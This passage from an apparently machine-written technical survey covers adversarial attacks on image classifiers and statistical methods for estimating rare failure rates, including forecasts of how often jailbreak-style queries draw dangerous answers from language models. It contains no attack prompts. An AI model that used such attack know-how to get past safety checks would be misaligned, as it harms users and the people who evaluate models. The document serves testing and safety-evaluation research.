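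The wrong class is either chosen at random or is the one whose name CLIP rates as most similar to the true class. The first five rows of the table are for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the last is for ViT-H. The third column gives the average error rate of the eight classifiers that the attack did not use. The *inception score* is higher when a standard classifier gives the images confident and varied labels. The *Fréchet distance* compares the features of two collections of images, and a lower distance means the collections are more alike. ImageNet-A is a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify.

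| Images | Error rate, attacked classifier | Error rate, eight others | Inception score | Fréchet distance to ImageNet | Fréchet distance to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 55.0 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| Classic pixel attack | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | – | – |
| Dai and colleagues' method, random class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 38.3 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| *NatADiff*, random class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 26.0 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
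| *NatADiff*, similar class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 43.2 | 51.4 | 95.9 |
| *NatADiff*, random class, on ViT-H | 98.5% | 70.0% | 15.3 | 88.0 | 93.5 |

Readers can learn little about the attacked classifier from the method's success rates against it. In the settings listed for ViT-H, the method makes up to five attempts at each image, increases the strength of the attack each time, and stops when one works.

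The errors of the other eight classifiers are more interesting because the attack never used those classifiers, but unaltered photographs are the wrong baseline for generated images. Classic perturbations raise these classifiers' error rate only from 5.7% to 7.3%. Dai and colleagues' method supposedly adds little more than such a perturbation, yet the classifiers get 31.4% of its images wrong. The most likely explanation is that they would also get many of this generator's images wrong without an attack. The 51.8% for random classes should therefore probably be compared with something near 30% rather than 6%, which still leaves a sizeable effect.

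The quality measures are hard to interpret too. By Fréchet distance, the similar-class images are closer to ImageNet than the unaltered photographs are. The distance also depends heavily on the number of images. In a test with 150 images, the random-class distance to ImageNet was 201.1, three times the figure for 2,000. Distance to ImageNet-A is used to measure resemblance to real mistakes, and only the random-class attack on ResNet-50 produced images that were clearly closer to it. The similar-class attack fooled the other classifiers more often, but its images were no closer to ImageNet-A than the unaltered photographs were.

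### Does the label survive the steering?

A picture steered towards both "burger" and "banana" may show both, or only a banana. If it shows both, a classifier that must choose one label has no single correct answer, and if it shows only a banana, "banana" is correct. *NatADiff* reports both kinds of picture at high values of $\mu$.

Raising $\mu$ improves most of the automatic measures, even when it turns the pictured object into something else. When the researchers raised $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5 in the random-class attack on ResNet-50, the average success rate over all nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%. The inception score rose from 26.1 to 32.0, and the distance to ImageNet fell from 67.7 to 61.7. A burger that has turned into a banana counts as a successful attack, and it can be an excellent picture of a banana. The researchers kept $\mu$ at 0.2 because they saw no such pictures at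 that value when they checked by eye.

They then asked 22 people to each judge whether 60 images showed the true class, the wrong class or neither. The answers were 91% true class, 7% wrong class and 2% neither. The 91% is close to the 87% to 89% that Song and colleagues measured for handwritten digits with a much older generator. If 9% of the images are invalid, at least 88% of the random-class images still fooled ResNet-50 and kept their label. The correction could matter more for the other classifiers, since all of them should answer "banana" when an image really shows a banana.

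The 91% is probably too high for the method as a whole. The study used only 148 easily recognised classes out of 1,000, because untrained people cannot reliably tell dog breeds apart. But the similar-class attack's pairs include similar breeds, so the study left out some of the cases where the label is most doubtful. Another reason is that participants were asked what the picture contained, and a picture with both a burger and a banana contains the true class.

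Sometimes the generated pictures are themselves flawed. In the random-class attack on ViT-H, the generator had difficulty producing pictures that would fool the classifier, and it filled them with visible artefacts. The researchers acknowledge that these artefacts inflate the success rate. This run had the worst inception score in the table and the highest error rate among the other classifiers, so ranking by success rate alone would put the least valid images first.

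### Latent attacks that leave the generator's surface

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the surface of images a generator can produce is too small. If the code has $k$ numbers, the surface has at most $k$ dimensions in a pixel space of many thousands, and it often contains no misclassified image close to the original. This is a problem for an attacker, but in a within-range test, finding no such image may correctly show that the model has no failure nearby.

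Their attack adds the difference between two decoded images, which they call a chord, to the original photograph $x$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \operatorname{dec}(z) - \operatorname{dec}(z_s),\qquad z_s=\operatorname{enc}(x).$$

This fixes the blurred-handle problem, because an unchanged code now gives back exactly the original photograph. Khine and colleagues also say that the change effectively doubles the dimensions available to the search. Their theorem proves only that the set of all possible chords has at most $2k$ dimensions. If the surface were a flat plane, the set would have no more dimensions than the plane. The attack also keeps $z_s$ fixed during the search, so for any one photograph it can reach only the generator's surface shifted by a constant amount, which still has at most $k$ dimensions. The shift explains why the attack works well more convincingly than extra dimensions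 do.

After the shift, the generator may not be able to produce the image, so it no longer guarantees that the image is within range. Instead, the label is protected by keeping the image close to the original. After 5,000 queries, the untargeted attacks on ImageNet and Places365 photographs scored above 0.99 on a structural-similarity measure whose maximum is 1. In this respect, Khine and colleagues' method is close to the classic attacks, even though it searches a latent space.

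Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, also combine a latent search with a pixel limit. They encode a photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and adjust the code over 150 steps to raise the classifier's loss, averaged over random resizings and crops. A penalty discourages changing any pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Attacks developed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16, a transformer, 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best rival method. The researchers attribute this to the smooth, large-scale changes that the decoder tends to produce.

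Part of the advantage may come from larger changes, because the penalty is mild. If every pixel value overshot the limit by another 16 steps, the penalty would be only about 0.6, while the loss that the search maximizes can easily grow by several units. The autoencoder also defines the range poorly. It represents a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 4,096 numbers, far more than the ten that Stutz and colleagues used, and it is designed to compress pictures of any kind. Shaar and colleagues' method is therefore better evidence about attacks that carry over between classifiers than about failures on ordinary inputs.

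### Real inputs that the generator cannot draw

A latent search misses any failure on a real input that the generator cannot produce, such as a chipped mug when almost none of the training photographs showed a chip.

Diffusion models trained on very large datasets cover much more, but steering narrows what they generate. *NatADiff* notes that classifier guidance makes samples match the class more closely but reduces their variety, and that the steered process no longer samples from the distribution the model learned. Strong guidance towards "burger" produces more typical burgers and fewer of the unusual ones that a classifier might be more likely to get wrong.

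A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is reliable. Jalal and colleagues argue that if the generator approximates the real data well and its outputs contain no bad pairs, there are none close to real images either. This holds for a system that replaces each input with a generated image before classifying it, but an ordinary classifier could be correct on every generated image and wrong on a real photograph a short distance away. The classic perturbations on FONTS likewise moved images a short distance off the surface.

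The engineer can measure part of the gap by taking new photographs, encoding and decoding each one, and running the classifier on both the photograph and its copy. If the two labels often differ, the copies are a poor substitute for real photographs. If the labels nearly always agree, she has some reason to trust a search near photographs like those, but none for kinds of mug she never photographed.

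## How can the limits of what a model handles be mapped and its failure rate measured?

The engineer whose classifier calls a mug a jug at 43 degrees knows that a failure exists, but not where reliable behaviour ends or how often ordinary pictures will fall past that point. She cannot learn either from the success rate of attacks. If each of the sixty narrow failure ranges in the earlier example were a thousand times narrower, a thorough enough search would still succeed every time, but the test error would fall from 0.5% to 0.0005%.

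### Pairs on either side of the limit

One way to find where a model stops being reliable is to collect pairs of similar inputs, one that the model handles and one that it gets wrong. Riccio and Tonella built a tool called DeepJanus to do this, described in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020). They call the resulting set of pairs the *frontier of behaviours*, and they tried the tool on a classifier of handwritten digits and on a system that steers a simulated car along its lane. DeepJanus moves the control points of the curves that form a digit's strokes, or points along a road's centre line, instead of editing pixels. It rejects roads that cross themselves.

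The search is evolutionary. It keeps a population of pairs, randomly changes one member of a pair, and lets the best-scoring pairs survive. Each pair $(m_1,m_2)$ gets two scores:

$$\max\;\big[\,s(m_1,m_2)-k\,d(m_1,m_2)\,\big],\qquad \min\; e(m_1)\,e(m_2).$$

Here $s$ is the distance to the nearest pair already in the archive, $d$ is the distance between the two members, and $k$ is a constant. The first score favours pairs that differ from those in the archive but whose members are similar to each other. For digits, $e$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other, so it is negative when the label is wrong. For the car, $e$ is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre. The product of the two members' $e$ values is negative only when the model handles one member correctly and fails on the other. DeepJanus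 then sets the second score to −1, so failing by a wider margin does not improve a pair's score.

The tester then has to check whether the limit falls within the range of inputs the model should handle. Riccio and Tonella used American highway guidelines, which rule out curves with a radius under 47 feet at the simulated car's speed of 15 miles per hour. Of the 142 roads on which a well-trained system left its lane, only one met the guidelines, and by less than half a foot. A poorly trained system, trained on a single wavy road, left its lane on 229 roads, of which 56 met the guidelines.

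The results for digits were less reassuring. People read the intended digit in 69 of 90 errors from a classifier with 99.1% test accuracy, compared with 82 of 90 from one with 84.3%. If the range includes any image people can recognize, most of the better classifier's sampled errors were still inside it. Riccio and Tonella argue that these images are hard for people too. On a scale from −2 to 2, people's average confidence in their correct answers was 0.46 for the better classifier's errors and 1.52 for the weaker one's. Since only one person judged each image, some of the 69 may have no clear correct answer.

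Riccio and Tonella also measure how far the frontier lies from a standard input, such as a straight road, and find that it is farther away for better models. That distance is a good summary if everything the model handles forms one region around the standard input. But Madan and colleagues' search of renders suggests that failures are scattered among successes, and an average distance can hide a small pocket of failures close to the standard input. A pair search can find such a pocket only if a random change lands in it. The result of one road in 142 is therefore good evidence against large failure regions on permitted roads, but much weaker evidence against narrow ones.

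### A grid of readable features

Frontier pairs don't come with a description of what makes an input difficult. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) sorts inputs by features that people can understand, such as how bold a digit's strokes are and how far it leans. Two features at a time form a grid, and the search tries to fill every cell with the input it can find on which the model does worst. It picks a filled cell at random, makes a small change to its input, runs the model on the result, and works out which cell the new input belongs to. The new input takes that cell if the cell is empty or if the model does worse on it than on the current one. Picking cells at random, instead of always starting from the worst one, spreads the search across the grid.

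In the most productive map for the simulated car, an average of 53.4 of the 111.8 filled cells contained a failure, 48.3 more than DeepJanus found in the same time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepJanus because its archive discards pairs that resemble those it already holds. DeepJanus recorded only about five failures per run in total.

The choice of features matters more than their number. That map uses the car's average position across the lane and the variation in its steering angle, which both describe the driving and not the road. A car that keeps close to the edge of its lane is already close to leaving it, so the map partly restates the failure. A map based on the number of turns and the sharpest curve would be more useful, since an engineer could measure both before anyone drives the road. Zohdinasab and colleagues found no region of high failure probability in that map.

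Their "misbehaviour probability" is the share of failures among the inputs that the search generated, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails on real handwriting. It exceeds 80% in some cells for thin digits that lean left, but such digits may be rare in practice, and the search makes new inputs by altering the worst ones it has found. Some of the failures may not be errors either. The researchers note that a bold 5 with a closed loop can pass for a 6 or a 9, and they don't report having human readers check the generated digits.

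### What a clean test record proves

To measure how often a model will fail in use, a tester can draw inputs at random in the way that use draws them. As in the earlier calculation for random draws, a model with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of one in a million and 10,000 tests, this is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.01}\approx 0.99,$$

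so 99% of such test runs would come back clean. To find out what a clean run rules out, set the chance equal to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A model with a failure rate higher than $3/n$ would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That bound is 300 times the true rate in the example, and she would need about three million tests without a failure to lower it to one in a million. The bound assumes that the test pictures come from the same distribution as the pictures the model sees in use.

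Testing on this scale can take more attempts than training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing, and it fell about once in 110,000 attempts. By the same rule, a tester would need about 330,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, while training took fewer than 300,000. When the researchers tried to choose the most reliable of 50 versions by random testing, 36 had no recorded falls and so could not be ranked.

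Developers of language models still report failure rates of zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% for one kind of misbehaviour, and a 2025 study that saw no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini. After 2,800 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.11%. At a million comparable requests a day, that would mean about 1,100 failures daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures in this way, by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. It also shows that the comparison between models changes with the definition of failure, so a rate is hard to interpret without that definition.

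### An unbiased rate from a biased search

A tester can concentrate on difficult inputs and still recover the true rate by giving less weight to failures on inputs that she tested more often than they occur. This is *importance weighting*. If use produces input $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the tester samples it with probability $q(x)$, her estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t ,$$

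where $c_t$ is 1 if test $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. On average the $q$ in the sampling cancels the $q$ in the weight, which leaves the rate under $p$.

Suppose the mug's handle is hidden in 1% of turntable views, and the classifier fails on 1% of those views and no others. Its failure rate is then one in 10,000, so 10,000 random photographs would contain one failure on average. If the engineer instead takes half of her 10,000 photographs with the handle hidden, she can expect 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so together they count as one failure in 10,000 tests. Both methods give the same estimate on average, but the second varies far less from one test run to the next because it is based on about 50 failures.

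A single failure with a large weight can change the estimate substantially. If the classifier had failed on one photograph with a visible handle, that failure would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and would nearly triple the estimate. If the engineer had taken no such photographs, she would have missed all failures of that kind and could not have known it from her data. The estimate is unbiased only if every input that the classifier could fail on has some chance of being selected. She also has to know both probabilities, or at least their ratio. The probability that a long chain of random changes produces a particular digit is hard to calculate, so the failures in a DeepHyperion map can't be reweighted this way.

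Uesato and colleagues used importance weighting with a *failure predictor*, a network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions. Their finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough training examples, so they trained the predictor on records from earlier in each agent's training, when failures were more common. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks for a simulated car, or 10,000 starting poses for the humanoid, and ran the agent only on the one that the predictor rated most dangerous. To estimate the failure rate, they accepted each random start with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then weighted the results to correct for this uneven sampling. If the predictor were exact, this method would give an estimate with the lowest possible variance.

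The table gives the number of test episodes each method needed. For finding a failure, this is the median over five agents. For estimating the failure rate, it is the number needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Agent | One failure, random | One failure, predictor | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
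| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor cut the number of tests needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The gain is smaller for the rate because estimating it requires a sample that covers every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure of any kind. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its weaker versions. If it has developed a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the starting conditions that lead to it as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the number of tests but protects against new failures only if they are common enough for random testing to find.

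*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) later applied importance weighting to prompts, sampling more often those likely to produce a chosen output. It compared this method with extrapolating from the model's internal activations.

### From the worst cases in a sample to deployment

Another approach is to measure how close each input in a small sample comes to failing, then extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for language models, which choose their words partly at random, so each query has its own probability $p$ of producing a bad answer. They convert it into a score,

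$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores the relation

$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above }\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

often holds. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in their sample. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they follow the line to the point where the share is $1/n$. With a sample of 1,000, the ten highest scores cover shares from about one in 100 to one in 1,000. A forecast for 100,000 queries therefore extends the line over twice the distance that the data cover.

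They tested the method on queries written to extract dangerous information from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and deployment size, 72% were.

The average error over all combinations was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must include some very large errors. Even if every forecast in the better 72% were off by a full factor of ten, the others would have to be off by an average of 3.5 powers of ten to produce that figure. Many of the probabilities were tiny, because the researchers mostly measured the chance of one exact sentence, and the average errors stayed below 0.02 in absolute terms. Still, a developer who gets a single forecast can't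 tell which group it belongs to.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failure-rate estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high causes false alarms or wasted checks. It proposes a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty for each. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

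The method did better on queries that were not designed to cause trouble. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 instructions that gave a model a role, such as sales or medical assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, for example power-seeking. Forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten, or about 15%. They were probably this accurate partly because some probabilities were already high in the sample and had little room to rise.

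All these forecasts assume that the queries a model receives in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample. They can also miss a separate kind of failure that occurs once in 50,000 queries, because the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary queries may contain no sign of it. A deliberate search might find that failure, but Jones and colleagues note that a search can also find cases too rare ever to arise in practice.

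### Newer estimates for language models

Two methods from 2026 measure a model's failures by making them artificially common. In one of them, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then use importance weighting to recover the unaltered model's rate. Their estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

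Reichherzer and colleagues start from two versions of a model, one before and one after extra training meant to suppress a failure. In their main example, that training taught the model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret codes safely. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 runs it typically doesn't fail at all. The method takes the change that the training made to the probability of each next *token* (a word or piece of a word) and reverses it:

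$$\log p_\alpha(u)=\log p_M(u)+\alpha\,\big[\log p_M(u)-\log p_N(u)\big]-\log Z_\alpha .$$

Here $p_M(u)$ and $p_N(u)$ are the probabilities of token $u$ before and after the extra training, and $Z_\alpha$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the model after the extra training, $\alpha=0$ gives the model before it, and higher values make the failure more common. At $\alpha=4.5$, 124 of 1,024 runs failed.

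Reichherzer and colleagues then extend a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, from that failure rate down to $\alpha=-1$. They calculate the line's slope from the token probabilities in the 124 failed runs, which show how quickly each failure would become rarer as $\alpha$ falls. They also reweight the same failures to get a second estimate. Of their 41 final estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. With about 1,000 checked runs, the method worked for failure rates down to about one in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

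Reweighting was more accurate when the failures all took one form. When they took several forms, the amplified model did not always produce all of them, and the straight line avoided some large errors. The engineer's test with too few ordinary views has the same weakness. Reweighting also needs full access to both versions of the model, which an outside tester often lacks.

Both methods estimate how often the model fails on a given prompt. To get a failure rate for actual use, the tester has to average over the prompts that users send, and that average can be hard to estimate. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They therefore measured many queries and, like Jones and colleagues before them, used extreme value theory to forecast the average and worst-case risk on untested queries.

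*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the agent to make such forecasts easier. It randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small sample and a large simulated deployment, and trains the agent so that the sample predicts the worst case in the deployment. The resulting forecast therefore applies to the fine-tuned agent, not the original.

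## Why do accurate models have failures so close to inputs they get right?

The sixty failure ranges on the engineer's turntable were close to every photograph only because they were evenly spaced around the circle. If they had been side by side, they would have been far from most photographs. With hundreds of dimensions instead of one angle, the even spacing is unnecessary. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved that on a high-dimensional sphere, even one solid block of errors lies close to most other points (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). Researchers still disagree about how much this explains errors on real pictures.

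### The bound on a sphere

The task in Gilmer and colleagues' paper is to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres share a centre in $n$ dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3, and every point on a given sphere is equally likely. A point is therefore in the range exactly when its distance from the centre is 1 or 1.3, and that distance determines its correct label.

Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and $\mu$ the share of that sphere that $E$ covers. The argument puts an upper limit on $d(E)$, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest point of $E$.

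1. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. For $n=500$ that is 0.045. A single coordinate follows roughly a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$.
2. A sphere looks the same from every side, so this holds for any direction. Whichever point one picks as the north pole, nearly all of the sphere lies in a thin band around the equator.
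3. Of all error sets of a given size, the one farthest from the other points on average is a cap, meaning everything above some height around one pole. This is a theorem from 1977 by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. Any other arrangement puts the errors at least as close.
4. A cap that covers a share $\mu$ of the sphere starts at the height that a bell curve exceeds with probability $\mu$. A random point sits near height 0 and has to climb about that far to reach the cap.

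The average distance is therefore at most about

$$d(E)\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $q$ of a bell curve lies. (The proof sketch in the paper has an extra factor of $\sqrt2$. The curve that the researchers plot leaves it out and matches their simulation of actual caps.)

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of $2.33/22.4\approx0.10$, and an error rate of one in a million gives $4.75/22.4\approx0.21$. Both distances are short, since two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance, and doubling it again would require an error rate of about one in $10^{21}$. In three dimensions, by contrast, a 1% cap is a small disc around the pole, and the average distance to it is about 1.2.

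The bound applies only if the classifier makes errors on the sphere, and the geometry does not make such errors inevitable.

### Networks with no recorded errors

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from 500-dimensional spheres. They tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it made no errors. We can be 95% confident that its error rate on each sphere is below 3 in 10 million, by the previous section's calculation for error-free tests.

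They then searched for errors on the spheres themselves. Starting from a random point, the search took up to 1,000 small steps that raised the loss, rescaling the point to its original length after each step. This kept the point on its sphere, so it stayed within range and its correct label did not change. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair were 1.25 apart.

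Geometry explains most of this closeness but perhaps not all of it. At an error rate of 3 in 10 million, the bound allows an average distance of up to 0.22, and more if the true rate is lower. If the network's errors formed a single cap at distance 0.18, they would cover about 3 in 100,000 points, and the test would have found around 300 errors on the inner sphere. So the errors probably lie somewhat closer to ordinary points than the bound requires. The true distance may be shorter still, since the search does not always find the nearest error.

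The match was better for networks whose error rates were high enough to measure. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of five sizes, and measured error rates and distances to the nearest error at several points in training. The distances were always close to the largest that the error rate allowed, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. On this task, then, a network's design affects how close its failures are almost entirely by changing its error rate.

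A simpler network shows how a model can be this accurate and still have failures nearby. It measures the input along 500 perpendicular axes and answers "inner sphere" when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2<1,$$

where $z_i$ is the coordinate along axis $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight. On the inner sphere the $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so the sum is an average of the weights. The network is correct everywhere on both spheres only if every weight lies between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, yet 325 of its 500 weights were outside those limits (394 according to a figure caption). A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so weights that are too high and too low average out. A search shifts the length towards axes with weights above 1 until the average passes 1. With unlimited fresh training data, the same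 network reached a solution without errors.

### Two boxes that anyone could tell apart

Madan and colleagues also tested an even easier task. Each input is a list of numbers. In one class every number is a uniform random draw between −10 and 10, and in the other every number lies between 20 and 40. Checking whether any one number is above 15 is enough to tell the classes apart. They trained five-layer networks on this task and mostly attacked only those with over 99% accuracy on new samples. Starting from 1,000 correctly classified points, CMA-Search looked for errors within the two classes' ranges for up to 1,500 rounds, a hundred times as many as in the image experiments. It found errors from close to 100% of the starting points.

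Enough training data lowered the attack rate, but the amount needed grew quickly with the number of dimensions. Data with 100 dimensions required almost 100 times as many training points as data with 20, and at 500 dimensions 10 million points were still too few. Adding failures the search had found to the training set did not help.

Chance also mattered a great deal. The researchers took one network that had become robust when trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions and varied one source of randomness at a time.

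| What varied | Average attack rate |
|---|---|
| The random choices in CMA-Search | 14% |
| The random order of training steps | 22% |
| The training points | 8% |
| The network's starting weights | 99% |

Madan and colleagues conclude that robustness at large dataset sizes depends strongly on the starting weights. Their comparison is slightly biased because they picked the original network for being robust. If only a few sets of starting weights lead to a robust network, a new set will usually lead to a fragile one. But in the other three rows, the original starting weights still led to robust networks with new training data, so a lucky training sample is unlikely to explain the original network's robustness.

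The attack rate on this task may also be less informative than it seems. The researchers require the failure to lie inside the box but set no other limit on how far the search may travel. If a network has one large region of errors in the box and the search can find it from any starting point, the attack rate is 100% however far away that region is. The rate would then mostly measure whether a network has such a region, which would also explain why it swings between nearly 0 and nearly 100%.

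### Inside the box but never sampled

A point in the 100-dimensional box can satisfy the definition of the range and still be unlike anything in the training set. Each coordinate of a sample from the lower box has a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{12}\approx5.8$, so the mean of 100 coordinates has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{12}\,\sqrt{100}}\approx0.58 .$$

A point whose coordinates average 8 can be inside the box, since no coordinate needs to exceed 10. But it is about 14 standard deviations from the centre, and the chance of drawing a mean of 8 or more is about one in $10^{58}$. It is also about 88 units from a typical sample, while two random samples are typically 82 apart.

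Suppose a classifier uses only the mean of each input. Among 10 million training points, the means in the lower box run from about −3 to 3, and in the upper box from about 27 to 33. Every cut-off between 3 and 27 fits all of the training data. A cut-off between 10 and 20 makes no errors anywhere in either box, but one at 8 leaves errors in the far corner of the lower box that random testing will never find. In 500 dimensions, the means in the lower box stay within about 1.3 of zero, so an even wider range of cut-offs fits the data. The training data contain no points with a mean of 8, so such points cannot explain why some networks became robust. Something else must have led those networks to a better boundary between the two answers, and the starting weights are an obvious candidate.

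The formal test of typicality from the first section doesn't detect this problem, because every point in a box passes it, just as every turntable angle does. But with 100 coordinates, nearly all samples fall in a thin slice of the box where high and low values cancel, and a point outside that slice is atypical in practice. This effect depends heavily on the number of coordinates: with ten settings, about as many as the camera has, a mean of 8 or more would turn up once in 3.6 million draws.

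A failure can therefore be "in-distribution", in the sense that the stated range covers the input and its label is certain, even if training gave the model no evidence about inputs of that kind. For the boxes, the error at the corner comes from extrapolation, although the rule is so simple that a person may reasonably expect a network to get the corner right. The sphere is better evidence in this respect because it has no corners, every point is as typical as every other, and a move of 0.18 changes the coordinate along any one direction by at most about four standard deviations.

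### Misplaced boundaries or spikes?

Madan and colleagues describe two possible explanations for these failures. The first is that the model changes its answer once, as it should, but in slightly the wrong place, because few training points fall near the true class boundary. All of its errors then lie close to that boundary. The second is that the learned function is irregular, with narrow spikes of wrong answers throughout the range. Training a model to vary more smoothly should remove the spikes but would not move a misplaced boundary.

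For the boxes, they tested this by drawing two-dimensional slices through the input space. One axis of each slice runs from a correctly classified point towards the failure that the search found, and the other runs in a random perpendicular direction. They coloured each point by whether it was outside the box and, if it was inside, whether the network classified it correctly. In every slice, moving towards the failure leads from correct answers into a single unbroken region of errors, and then out of the box. If the failure were a narrow spike, there would have been correct answers again on its far side.

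This is good evidence for a misplaced boundary, though the slices could miss spikes in other directions. It fits less well with Madan and colleagues' explanation that more data is needed because the number of places where the true class changes grows combinatorially with the number of dimensions. Two boxes have one gap between them in any number of dimensions, but the part of each box that samples never reach grows as dimensions are added.

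The sphere networks also show that a function need not be irregular for its failures to be both very rare and close to every input. On a random slice through the 500 dimensions, the two-layer network's boundary was close to a perfect circle midway between the two spheres. On a slice through two of the worst errors, it misclassified the entire outer circle, even though such errors are too rare to show up in 20 million samples. The simpler network's boundary can't have spikes, because it is always a smooth, stretched sphere.

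The researchers could not draw such slices for images, because they had no clear definition of where one category of object turns into another. They still count their image results as support for misplaced boundaries, which seems too strong. Moving a camera around a chair never turns the chair into a guitar, so the camera settings for one object contain no true class boundary that a failure could be near. The crowding of high-dimensional space also does little to explain the nearby failures, since the camera has only ten settings. The measured distances suggested that failures are scattered among successes, which is the pattern spikes would produce.

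But a misplaced boundary could also produce scattered failures. As the engineer's mug turns, its picture traces a winding path through the space of all pixel values. If that path runs close alongside a smooth boundary between "mug" and "jug", it may cross back and forth many times, and each crossing starts or ends a narrow range of bad angles. The classifier's confidence between the failures would help distinguish the two cases. If it stays near 50%, the path is probably following a boundary, whereas high confidence interrupted by sudden drops would be more consistent with spikes. Madan and colleagues published attack rates and distances, which aren't enough to tell which case applies.

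### Data from a smooth generator

The sphere bound applies only to data spread evenly over a sphere. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth generative model produces the data from random latent codes. They derived upper limits on how robust any classifier can be to small input changes, and showed that some of these changes should fool several classifiers.

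The simplest case shows how the geometry carries over. Suppose the latent codes follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the classifier gives each of two labels to half of the generated images. Suppose also that the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, so codes at distance $r$ give images at most $Lr$ apart. As with caps on the sphere, the division of the latent space that keeps points farthest from the other label is a flat cut. It follows that

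$$\Pr[\text{no image with the other label within distance } Lr]\;\le\;2\,\big(1-\Phi(r)\big),$$

where $\Phi(r)$ is the share of a bell curve below $r$ standard deviations. For $r=2$ the right-hand side is 4.6%. At least 95% of the images therefore have a neighbour with the other label no more than two latent units away. If the code has 100 numbers, two random codes are typically about 14 units apart.

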